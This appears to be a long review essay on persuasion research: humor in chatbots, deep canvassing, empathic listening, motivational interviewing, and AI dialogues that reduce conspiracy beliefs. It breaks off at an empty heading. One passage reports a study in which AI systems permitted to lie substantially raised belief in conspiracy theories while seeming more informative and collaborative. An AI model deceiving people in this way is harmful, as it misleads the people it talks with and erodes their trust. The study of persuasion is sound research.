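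A joke that weakens a message can still be worth telling if it brings in enough listeners. Research on humorous public-service advertising found that humor made the problems the advertisements addressed seem more trivial, but people liked the funnier advertisements more, and found the ones they liked more persuasive. The researcher concluded that humor may be worthwhile because it could reach a larger audience, not because it persuades better.

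### Whether language models are funny

A chatbot that tells bad jokes gains none of these advantages. In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and members of the public the same prompts for jokes. Other people then rated the jokes without knowing who had written them. The study also compared ChatGPT's satirical headlines with ones published by the professional writers of *The Onion*, a satirical magazine. Raters found the chatbot's material at least as funny as the human material.

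That model is now several generations old, but newer models have not always done better. *Oogiri* is a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), people rated language models' answers below those of middling human players, while language models rated the same answers as highly as those of the best humans. The two findings need not conflict, because ordinary people and a set of written headlines may be easier to beat than people who are good at a particular game.

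The generous marks matter because researchers increasingly use language models as judges. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ranked nine models by having other models choose the funnier of two jokes. Two judges produced nearly the same ranking, and on difficult pairs the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Ajayi and Mitra also found that humor depended on comic techniques such as incongruity, brevity and escalation, and that smaller models trained for comedy could match much larger ones. Their method can show which of two models is funnier, but if the judges favor machine-written jokes in general, a high rank doesn't establish that a model is as funny as a good comedian.

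Human comedians often joke about who they are, and a chatbot can do the same. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, interviewed comedians and built an AI stand-up act that joked about being a machine. An audience of 32 people found it funnier than an ordinary GPT chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues object to AI systems that claim feelings or experiences they don't have. Joking about being software avoids such claims, which may be an advantage for a persuader. Nobody has tested whether people also trust a chatbot that jokes this way more.

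### Whether joking chatbots persuade

No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of humor when an AI system argues with people about a disputed opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experiments, lists five factors that researchers have studied, none of which is humor: the form of the interaction, the model's size and capability, whether people are told that the source is an AI, the design of the instructions to the model, and personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds no clear difference between single messages and conversations, or between politics and health. It had only eight sets of results for single messages and four for conversations, so it could hardly have examined something as specific as jokes.

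The closest evidence comes from chatbots that encourage people to walk. In *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (2024), Sun, Teljeur and colleagues randomly assigned 66 people (average age 24) to a humorous chatbot, a plain one, or none. Each chatbot user had five conversations over ten days, on subjects such as setting goals and celebrating small successes. The researchers wrote the plain script, then had GPT-4 make it funnier. Where the plain chatbot asked what had kept a user from reaching their step goal, the humorous one asked "were your feet on strike demanding higher wages?"

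People with the humorous chatbot walked an average of 8,349 steps a day, compared with 6,210 for people with a plain chatbot that gave the same advice and 6,466 for people with no chatbot. The difference between the humorous group and each of the other two was statistically significant.

An extra 2,100 steps a day is a large effect for a few jokes, and it calls for caution. Steps also rose significantly from the week before the experiment only in the humorous group, but Sun and colleagues tested each group's change separately. Comparing the changes directly would be more convincing. The humorous chatbot also offered "fun facts" based on what users had written, so it may have done better partly because it was more informative or personal.

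Sun and colleagues tried to find out how the humor worked. Users of the humorous chatbot scored higher on a questionnaire about engagement (35.3 out of 50, compared with 31.6), which asked, for example, whether they would like to continue with the chatbot. They were no more motivated to exercise. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about 718 of the additional steps to engagement, which left about 1,468 unexplained. Engagement may therefore account for only a third of the effect. The researchers described it as a complete explanation because the unexplained part wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for that part ran from −145 to 3,013 steps.

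*WalkMore*, by Sharma, Sawian and Duggirala, reports a similar trial with 100 people in India, who received one reminder a day for a week. ChatGPT wrote all the reminders. Half of the participants got humorous ones in a style of comedy they preferred, and reported going for a walk because of the reminder on an average of 1.92 days, compared with 1.02 days for those who got plain reminders.

The published statistics weaken this result. Sharma and colleagues support it with a test of whether the scores in the two groups are equally spread out, which doesn't show whether the averages differ. Comparing the averages, using the means and standard deviations they report, does give a significant difference (p of about .03). But the humorous group also reported walking on more days for reasons unrelated to the reminders (2.48 days compared with 1.18), and that gap is larger. Perhaps the humorous group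 contained keener walkers to begin with. The researchers collected step counts beforehand but didn't use them to check this. Or perhaps the jokes made people more likely to answer the chatbot's daily question about walking, in which case they increased engagement with the chatbot but not necessarily exercise.

Neither trial shows that people stay longer with a chatbot that jokes. Sun and colleagues fixed the number of conversations in advance and sent reminders. The WalkMore chatbot had an option to quit the study, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many people in each group used it.

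An experiment with older adults was less encouraging. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026), 31 people aged 61 to 82 read four short stories about someone trying to build a healthy habit. GPT-4o mini wrote the stories, but the researchers presented them as posts by other older people. Two were humorous and two were not, and one of each kind was based on the reader's own health goals and difficulties.

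Separate raters scored the humorous stories about 2 points funnier on a 10-point scale. But humor made no significant difference to how much readers empathized with the narrator, or to how relatable, relevant or authentic they found the story, and the estimated effects were all slightly negative. Readers also did not favor the humorous stories when asked which one made them most interested in reading more. Personalization had a clearer effect: 26 of the 31 readers chose a personalized story as the most relevant.

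The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because more than half of the ratings were at the top of the scale. The readers' comments suggest they noticed the humor. One said it made the narrator "more likable" and "easier to listen to". Another enjoyed the first humorous story but grew "kind of tired of this reading style" after reading only four stories in one sitting.

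## Canvassers who listen with empathy and respect

A persuader can also win goodwill by talking less and asking more. Political campaigners have good reason to try this. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled experiments on US general elections and concluded that "the best estimate of the effects of campaign contact and advertising" was zero. In *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) quotes that estimate, blames the result on campaigners' methods rather than voters, and argues that listening could work better.

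Deep canvassing is the best-studied version of this idea. The canvasser asks what a person thinks, listens without judging the answer, and exchanges personal stories before making any arguments. It relies on empathy and on respect for someone whose views the canvasser may find offensive.

### Ten minutes at the door

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) describes how canvassers used the method to change people's views of unauthorized immigrants. The canvasser first asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what considerations he sees on each side. If he says something hostile, she shows interest and doesn't object. She tells him about an immigrant she knows, or about herself if she is one, and asks him about a time someone showed him compassion when he really needed it. She then asks questions that encourage him to connect the two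 stories himself. She waits until after this to correct common misconceptions and explain her own position. Finally, she asks whether the conversation has changed his mind, and why.

Telling stories and listening without judgment are both supposed to reduce counterarguing. In theory, people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting a mistake and can make them feel manipulated. A voter who hears the statistic that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they will still compete for jobs, but he can't easily rebut a story about someone's cousin. Listening without judgment should help too, because he doesn't have to defend himself against an accusation of bigotry.

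In 2014 the journal *Science* published a striking result for deep canvassing, but it retracted the paper the next year after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found irregularities that pointed to falsified data. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment with 501 people in South Florida, which they published in 2016. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. But the canvassers listened, told stories, explained who transgender people are and made arguments, and any of these might have caused the change.

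Kalla and Broockman tried to narrow this down in their 2020 paper. They invited 217,600 registered voters in Tennessee and California to take an online survey that didn't mention canvassing, and 7,870 took it. They randomly assigned these people to one of three visits. The full version followed the steps above. The abbreviated version left out the exchange of stories but kept the opening questions, the corrections and the arguments. The third was a placebo, a one-minute chat about something else. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. Two further experiments, one of them by phone, used deep canvassing to reduce prejudice against transgender people.

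The table gives the effects on prejudice and policy views combined, in standard deviations, compared with the placebo.

| Conversation | Whose stories | Effect on everyone reached | Effect on those who began the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transgender people (2016) | Canvasser's, voter's and a video | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants, full version | Canvasser's and voter's | 0.08 | 0.12 |
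| Immigrants, abbreviated version | None | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Transgender people, in person | Canvasser's, voter's and a video | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, in person | Video only | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Canvasser's and voter's | 0.04 | 0.08 |

An effect of 0.08 is small. It means the average person in the full group held more favorable views than about 53% of the placebo group. The share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. But the effect lasted for months, and people completed the last follow-up survey about four and a half months after the visit. The effect probably didn't come from politeness, because the surveys seemed unrelated to the canvassers.

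These experiments also let people leave, unlike most of those covered so far. About 70% of the people canvassers reached for the full conversation about immigrants finished it. Among those who began the conversation, the phone version worked nearly as well as the in-person ones (0.08 compared with 0.10). But the figures imply that only about half of the people reached by phone began it, so the effect on everyone reached by phone was half as large.

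The abbreviated version had no detectable effect, and the gap between it and the full version (0.06) was statistically significant. Kalla and Broockman therefore suggested that the nonjudgmental exchange of stories might be necessary. That was a reasonable reading, but the two visits differed in several ways. In the full conversation, both sides shared stories, the canvasser had far more opportunity to listen, and the visit lasted 11 minutes on average instead of 5. Kalla and Broockman acknowledged the difference in length and noted that filling the gap with extra arguments would have created a different problem.

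In one version of the second transgender experiment, canvassers showed voters a video of other people's stories, and neither side told any of their own. This worked as well as the version in which they also exchanged stories. The result suggests that the stories don't have to come from the canvasser or the voter. It is weaker evidence about whether canvassers need to listen, because they were still trying to be nonjudgmental.

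### Stories with and without good listening

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Two of the researchers, Broockman and Kalla, were testing an assumption behind their own earlier work. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the US about unauthorized immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would listen attentively and without judgment, so a conversation could include either, both or neither.

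With four groups, researchers can measure the story's effect separately for people whose canvasser listened well and people whose canvasser didn't. In an invented example, the story might raise support for immigrants by 2 points when the canvasser listens poorly. If good listening makes people more receptive, the same story should raise support more when she listens well, perhaps by 5 points.

Santoro and colleagues found that the story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and that the effect was still present at the follow-up five weeks later. The story was just as effective without good listening, although people whose canvassers listened well thought better of them and thought more about the message.

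The experiment is strong evidence that a story can work without especially good listening, but weaker evidence that listening adds nothing. With about 370 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two story effects would be about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can shrink that margin, perhaps by half. The experiment could still easily miss an extra effect from good listening of 0.06, the size of the gap between the full and abbreviated visits in 2020.

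### Why the listening might not have helped

People noticed the listening and responded by liking the canvasser more and engaging more with the conversation. This counts against one possible explanation for the lack of effect, that the canvassers didn't listen well enough to matter. Liking and engagement are two of the ways manner might persuade, so both increases should have helped.

Perhaps listening added little because the conversations already included a story. Kalla and Broockman expected both to reduce resistance, and if a story already stops people from arguing back, a sympathetic listener can't reduce their objections much further. If so, listening should help more when the message consists of arguments, which people find easier to rebut. The 2020 experiment doesn't settle this, because its abbreviated visits had arguments but no long, sympathetic exchange. A direct test would compare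 good and ordinary listening in conversations that use arguments without stories.

Trust may also matter less for a story than for a factual claim, such as the neighbor's figures for running costs. Someone who hears about an immigrant separated from her children can feel sympathy without relying much on the canvasser's expertise. This would explain why a better opinion of the canvasser didn't produce a larger effect, but nobody has tested it by varying how much a message depends on trust.

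The extra thinking need not favor the persuader, since people who start out opposed may think of more reasons to stay opposed. A canvasser who asks a man to explain his objections to immigration gives him several minutes to practice them. Listening might then persuade some people but make others more opposed, so that the average effect is near zero.

The canvassers who didn't practice high-quality listening were still professionals holding a conversation, so the experiment compared better listening with worse listening and didn't test the effect of disrespect. Open disrespect can make a persuader less effective, as with Chaiken's insulting administrator. A persuader may need to be civil but gain little from listening more attentively.

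*Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), an article in The Varsity, a Toronto student newspaper, reports that the researchers still suggest listening to highly resistant people, since it may make them more open to changing their minds later. The follow-up found no such effect within five weeks, though it could have missed a small or rare one.

### Speakers who move toward the middle

The best evidence for listening comes from experiments in which the listener makes no argument. Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to Understand*, define high-quality listening as a combination of attention, comprehension and good intentions toward the speaker. A good listener keeps eye contact, asks relevant questions, and checks that she has understood by restating the speaker's point in her own words, but she doesn't have to agree with it.

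In three of the four experiments, students in Israel spent ten minutes on Zoom explaining their opinion to someone who supposedly held the opposite one. The listener had about 15 hours of training and offered no counterarguments. Half of the students got high-quality listening, and the rest got "moderate" listening, with little feedback and at least one moment when the listener seemed distracted.

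The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the midpoint of a 9-point scale, so the maximum was 4. After good listening, extremity fell by 0.37 points in the experiment on COVID-19 vaccination cards, with 195 students, and by 0.31 points in the one on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), with 241 students. After moderate listening, it rose slightly in both experiments, but chance could explain the increases.

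But the students' average opinion of the policies didn't differ significantly between the groups. Opinions can become less extreme without changing the average. If an enthusiast moves from 9 to 8 and an opponent moves from 1 to 2, the average stays at 5. That result would suit a mediator better than a campaigner for basic income, who would have softened one opponent but also made one supporter less enthusiastic.

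Attitude extremity hardly changed among the 71 students who opposed basic income, and it dropped most clearly among those who had called themselves neutral. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, as Itzchakov and colleagues stress. They also warn that especially strong political opinions might not soften in this way.

This evidence is therefore compatible with Santoro's. Itzchakov and colleagues asked whether people hold their views less rigidly after someone listens to them, while Santoro and colleagues asked whether people move toward the persuader's side. The Israeli students gave their opinions right after the conversation, while the Americans answered again five weeks later. The students also heard no persuasive story that could compete with the effect of the listening. Other experiments on political conversations, some of them imagined, also found that good listening made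 speakers more open to their political opponents without changing their political attitudes.

In both Santoro's experiment and Itzchakov's, listening improved the conversation more than it changed opinions. The students who discussed basic income felt much closer to a good listener than to a moderate one. They rated how much the conversation had made them think at 5.60 on a 9-point scale after good listening, compared with 3.22 after moderate listening. But they rated the change in their own opinion at only 2.39, compared with 1.48.

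Itzchakov and colleagues think that the closeness led to the thinking, which then made opinions milder. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of related research, likewise argues that people reflect more openly when they feel safe with a listener. The statistical analysis fits that sequence, but the researchers varied only the listening, so they can't establish that each later step caused the next. Santoro's results are a reason for doubt, because listening there improved people's view of the canvasser and made them think more, but didn't make the story more persuasive. Itzchakov and colleagues also mention reciprocity as a possible explanation. Students might have softened their views in return for the listener's attention, which would be closer to wanting to please her than to open-minded reflection.

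Another result from the basic income experiment suggests how listening could work against a persuader. Students with a good listener were more likely to think they had changed the listener's mind, although the listener had only nodded, asked questions and summarized. They rated that change at 4.87, about twice as high as the change in their own opinion. If people mistake attention for agreement, a canvasser who listens very well may leave a voter more confident that reasonable people share his view. The vaccination card experiment found no such significant difference, so the effect is possible but not established.

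Among the same students, those with a good listener rated their willingness to talk to that person again at 7.46, compared with 5.39 for those with a moderate listener, a difference of 1.12 standard deviations. This is one of the larger effects in research on likeability, and it concerns something most experiments can't measure, which is whether likeability could help a persuader by getting them more time with people. But the students only rated their willingness. They had ten minutes to fill and were earning course credit, so the experiment couldn't show whether good listening would have kept them there. Separate experiments on political conversations found a much smaller and less consistent effect on willingness to talk again, averaging 0.20.

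Listening this well is also hard to teach. Itzchakov and colleagues note that telling people to listen better doesn't reliably work. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* found that training only slightly improved listening and the sense of connection, but the participants were discussing their strengths of character, and most people probably listen well to that already. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) brought together people from different countries with opposing attitudes. Those who took the training felt closer to their conversation partners and showed some attitude change, though the paper describes its evidence as only "semi-causal". The cost of training people is one reason to try software, as in the experiment *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, where a language model led the conversation.

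### Wording that signals respect

Even without ten minutes to listen, a persuader can show respect through her wording. In *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans and colleagues studied language that signals a willingness to engage with opposing views. They had people rate replies from disagreements, then trained a program to identify the wording that made a reply seem receptive. People seemed receptive when they acknowledged the other person's point, emphasized areas of agreement, hedged their claims, and phrased things positively ("it helps to" instead of "you shouldn't").

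The neighbor could tell the man that heat pumps obviously work in cold weather and that he is wrong to worry. Or she could say that she understands his worry, that she agrees a warm house comes first, and that her own heat pump has usually coped well. The second version makes the same basic claim, though less forcefully. A hedge like "usually" may be accurate as well as polite.

Yeomans and colleagues studied receptive wording in several settings. Partners who found a government executive receptive in a policy discussion also considered that executive a better teammate and adviser. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Both results are correlations, and receptive people may also differ in other ways. But in an experiment, readers found people who followed a short "recipe" for receptive wording more attractive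 as future collaborators and rated their messages as more persuasive.

People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. Receptive wording may be most useful in disputes that people can abandon, because it draws fewer attacks and makes others more willing to collaborate, which gives the writer more chances to make a case. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteer editors can stop replying whenever they like.

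### People who already half want to change

For decades, counselors have used empathic listening to change behavior. Motivational interviewing, developed by the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, is a method for helping people who feel ambivalent about a change, such as a smoker who wants to quit but enjoys smoking. The counselor asks what he likes about cigarettes and what worries him, reflects his answers back, and draws out his own reasons for stopping, rather than lecturing him about cancer. In *Why listening well can make disagreements less damaging*, Itzchakov sees his own findings as consistent with this approach.

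In 2010, Brad Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies of motivational interviewing for drinking, smoking, drug use, diet, exercise and other behaviors. The method had an average effect of 0.28 standard deviations compared with weak alternatives such as a waiting list or a leaflet. Its advantage over other specific treatments was 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically significant. So the method works, but about as well as treatments that put less emphasis on empathy.

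Motivational interviewing also includes much more than kindness. The counselor steers the conversation toward the client's reasons for change, much as a deep canvasser asks questions that lead a voter to connect two stories. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 36 studies, Molly Magill and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this technique from that of the counselor's relationship with the client. When counselors followed the technique more closely, clients spoke more in favor of change relative to against it, and clients who did so later reduced their risky behavior more. Both links were weak, with correlations of .11 and .16. The researchers found no support for the idea that the counselor's empathy and respect produced the improvement. But the counselors were probably all fairly empathic, so these correlations can't show how clients would respond to a cold one.

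These clients are more ambivalent than many of the people political canvassers try to persuade. The smoker already has reasons to quit, and a good listener can help him find them. A man who firmly opposes immigration may have no such reasons to change his mind. Listening alone would then mostly bring out his objections, and the canvasser would have to offer something new, such as a story. The Tennessee Immigrant and Refugee Rights Coalition's *Deep canvassing in Tennessee* describes the group's aim in the 2020 study as moving "conflicted individuals". If listening works mainly on such people, it should have helped persuade the more conflicted participants in Santoro's experiment, even if the average effect was zero. Testing this would require measuring ambivalence before the conversation and recruiting enough people to compare the groups.

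Clients can also stop coming, although some attend under pressure from a court or their family. Lundahl and colleagues found that motivational interviewing made people more likely to take part in treatment. That helps a counselor, who gets another chance to help a smoker quit if he comes back the next week. Santoro's participants each had a single conversation of about ten minutes, so this advantage could not have appeared.

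## AI conversations with conspiracy believers

Better listening didn't make the canvassers' stories more persuasive, but it might still help arguments persuade. Conspiracy theories are a hard test for arguments because they explain important events as secret plots by powerful people, so a believer can dismiss any evidence against the theory as part of the cover-up. Corrections have usually had modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

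*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a much larger effect with a chatbot. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. An AI model summarized this in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They rated it again after three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the belief. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

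The journal *Science* later warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. The errors don't seem to have changed the result. The corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers instead of the original 2,190 and still shows a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

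The AI gave people evidence, but it was also patient and courteous, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. A man whose relatives roll their eyes at his theory might be less defensive with a chatbot that responds politely. If that explains the results, the chatbot worked for the reasons people give for the success of deep canvassing and motivational interviewing, and the facts mattered much less than they seemed to.

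### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this explanation and several others in two experiments with 2,193 US adults. Each variation changed one feature of the standard conversation. If belief fell less than it did in the standard conversation, that feature had probably mattered.

The first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose confidence in their theories averaged 82 out of 100 at the start. The AI was a version of GPT-4. The table leaves out two versions that differed from the standard one only in how the researchers measured belief and that gave similar results.

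| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | Told the AI to provide accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Open about its aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Told participants that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
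| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version differed detectably from the standard one. Among people who began above the scale's midpoint, 16.5% ended below it after the standard version, compared with 5.7% after the no-facts version.

In the standard conversation, someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave might learn that the flag had a rod along its top edge. The no-facts AI was told to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but not to use counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. It acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, offered stories and analogies about false beliefs, and asked people to think about those affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

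The 3.8 points probably overstate the no-facts AI's effect, because people who start near the top of a scale tend to give lower ratings when they answer again. The second experiment measured this drop by having some people talk to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves 9.5 points for the standard conversation and 2.4 for the no-facts one, or about a quarter as much. This assumes the drop was the same in both experiments.

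The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, also tested whether a conversation was necessary. Some participants had the standard three rounds, while others read a single message answering the reasons they had given. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the single message. With the drift removed, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 58% to 101%, so the extra rounds may have added a good deal or nothing. Still, a single message, even a courteous one, leaves little time to build a relationship and no chance to respond patiently to objections.

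### Where the rapport was

These comparisons say something about rapport only if some versions contained more of it than others. To find out, Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies. A statistical analysis then grouped strategies that tended to occur together into five components:

- facts and evidence, which includes pointing out logical flaws and offering other explanations
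- sources and experts
- rapport, which includes validating the participant, finding shared values and attending to feelings
- stories, metaphors and examples
- harms and empathy, which mostly means asking people to consider how their belief affects others

The table shows how the no-facts version differed from the standard one, in standard deviations. The last column shows how many more points belief fell when the AI used one standard deviation more of a component, holding the other components and the version constant.

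| Component | No-facts version compared with standard | Extra fall in belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts and evidence | −1.90 | 4.85 |
| Sources and experts | −0.77 | 3.24 |
| Rapport | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Stories | +1.83 | −1.09 |
| Harms and empathy | +0.58 | −0.83 |

The no-facts AI offered as much rapport as the standard AI and used far more stories and more appeals to empathy, but it persuaded people much less. The inform-only AI scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than the standard AI but gave about as much evidence, and it reduced belief just as much. The short version had similar results. Its conversations were about half as long (588 words compared with 1,226), and the model shortened them mainly by cutting social material, so rapport fell by 1.12 standard deviations while the evidence score fell by only 0.35.

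This is the paper's best evidence on rapport because the researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so differences between participants can't easily explain the results. However, the researchers didn't design the versions to vary rapport.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence, because the AI wrote each message in response to what the person had said. It may have been gentlest with people who seemed most attached to their theory. Those people would have been hard to persuade anyway, which could hide a benefit of gentleness. The ratings also cover only the first message, before much rapport could develop.

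Stories did poorly here, although in Santoro's canvassing experiment a story changed minds with or without good listening. Both results can hold because the stories differed in the evidence they provided. A canvasser who describes an undocumented immigrant she knows gives the voter some evidence, however limited, of what such people are like, whereas an analogy about how easily people fool themselves provides no evidence about whether astronauts landed on the moon.

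### What participants said had persuaded them

At the end of the first experiment, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, and asked everyone else why the comments hadn't persuaded them. GPT-4o sorted the answers, except those from the no-facts version. Most of the 584 people whose belief had fallen credited facts, logic and evidence that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The 474 others complained of thin evidence and a lack of depth, but also of bias.

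People often can't tell what changed their minds. Someone who relaxed because the AI was polite, and then took its evidence seriously, would remember the evidence. The question was also about the AI's comments, which invites answers about their content. The complaints may be more informative, since people who distrusted the AI had no reason to hide it.

Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total) and found that the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a 7-point scale. People with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points more than similar people who discussed something else. Participants already had this trust when they arrived, so the result doesn't show whether a pleasant manner can create more trust.

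The effect also did not depend on people knowing that they were talking to a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which some were led to believe they were talking to a human expert, and their conspiracy beliefs fell by a comparable amount.

### What the experiments could have missed

Most of the altered versions in the first experiment had 127 to 137 people each, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. That is more than half of the standard conversation's effect. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as humor's average effect on persuasion, 0.26, and would almost certainly have missed one as small as the 0.06 difference between the two canvassing visits about immigrants.

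The study was too small to show whether the inform-only version was less persuasive than the standard version. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.7 points less persuasion with the inform-only version to 4.9 points more. Cutting most of the rapport may not have weakened the effect at all, or it may have reduced it by a third. The researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many people to detect a 2-point difference reliably.

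The experiments also never included an unpleasant AI comparable to Chaiken's insulting administrator. In the debate version, the researchers changed what they told participants but gave the AI the same instructions as in the standard version. Its first messages scored about the same on all five components in both versions. The researchers also still told participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". So the result shows that people who expect an argument can still change their minds when it turns out to be civil.

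The no-facts version is also an imperfect test of friendliness, because an AI that insists a theory is false and answers requests for proof with an analogy may seem evasive or condescending. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions for this version removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and precision. A sympathetic AI that didn't press its own view might have done better.

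Some evidence suggests that it wouldn't have. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people who discussed a misconception about money with a language model that wasn't trying to correct it changed their beliefs no more than people who did an unrelated task. Such conversations also entrenched misconceptions more than having people write out their own reasons did. One possible explanation is that people took the model's attention for agreement, as Itzchakov's students did with a good listener.

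Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI systems fact-check election fraud claims with Republicans who believed them. One version tailored its arguments to the information behind a person's belief, and another to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. Because both versions also checked the facts, the study tested appeals to values only as an addition to evidence, not as a replacement for it.

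Together, the experiments strongly suggest that friendliness without evidence does little to persuade conspiracy believers. They offer much weaker support for the claim that friendliness adds nothing to good evidence, and nobody has tested whether good evidence still persuades believers when it is delivered rudely.

### When there are few facts to offer

If an AI persuades conspiracy believers mainly through facts, it should be less persuasive just after an event, when little is known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some believers had a debunking conversation with an AI, while others read a sheet of 15 checked facts about the event or talked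 to an AI about cats and dogs.

Compared with the conversation about pets, the debunking conversation reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk one, while the fact sheet reduced it by only about 1 point in each. Evidence probably has to address what a particular person believes. The fact sheet was the same for everyone, whereas the single message in *Just the Facts* addressed each person's reasons and worked nearly as well as a full conversation. That result makes it less likely that the fact sheet did worse because it lacked the give and take of conversation.

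In the Trump conversations, where the AI had less information to draw on, it used fewer logical and factual rebuttals than in conversations about older theories. It spent more sentences on what was still unknown, on questions that prompted reflection, and on the need for credible sources. The researchers also coded for rapport, but the changes they highlight were toward caution and critical thinking. The no-facts AI was not allowed to use either of these, so reasons in general, and not only facts, may be what matters.

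In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. When the researchers allowed the AI to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants found the AI that argued for the conspiracy more informative and collaborative, and afterward reported more trust in AI, but it wasn't consistently more persuasive than the AI that argued against. Telling the pro-conspiracy AI to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive, which suggests that it had relied more on false or misleading claims than on likeability.

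### Who finishes the conversation

All of this evidence comes from people who had signed up for paid online studies. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, only 2.9% of those who began the AI conversation dropped out before the final rating, with no significant difference between versions of the AI. Three of 132 people dropped out with the no-facts AI, and three of 130 with the inform-only AI. With so few dropouts, the experiment can't show whether warmth keeps people talking.

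Some participants left even though they were being paid. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking group, compared with 3 in the group that talked about pets and none in the fact-sheet group. The debunking group was about twice as large as each of the others, so its members were roughly five times as likely to leave as those who talked about pets. Some may have left because they were told they were wrong, and a gentler manner might have kept them. But in the Kirk experiment, which used a newer model, people left the two kinds of conversation at nearly the same rate.

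Length can also put people off. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% dropped out of the full conversation and 0.8% out of the single-message version, although 5 of the 18 who quit the conversation had received no message from the AI because of a technical failure. The gap could be much wider outside a paid study. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the full conversation reduced belief by 13.2 points more and the single message by 10.3 points more. The single message would therefore reduce belief more in total if at least 28% more people were willing to read it than to finish the conversation (13.2 ÷ 10.3 = 1.28).

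## AI against debaters and fundraisers

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so evidence is an obvious way to argue against them. Opinions about immigration or taxes also depend on people's values, so being agreeable might make them easier to change. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), led three large projects on how AI changes what people think and do. One compared an AI that listens with an AI that lists facts, and another asked people how much they had enjoyed talking to an AI or a human expert, though none of the projects was about likeability.

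### Eight ways to instruct an AI

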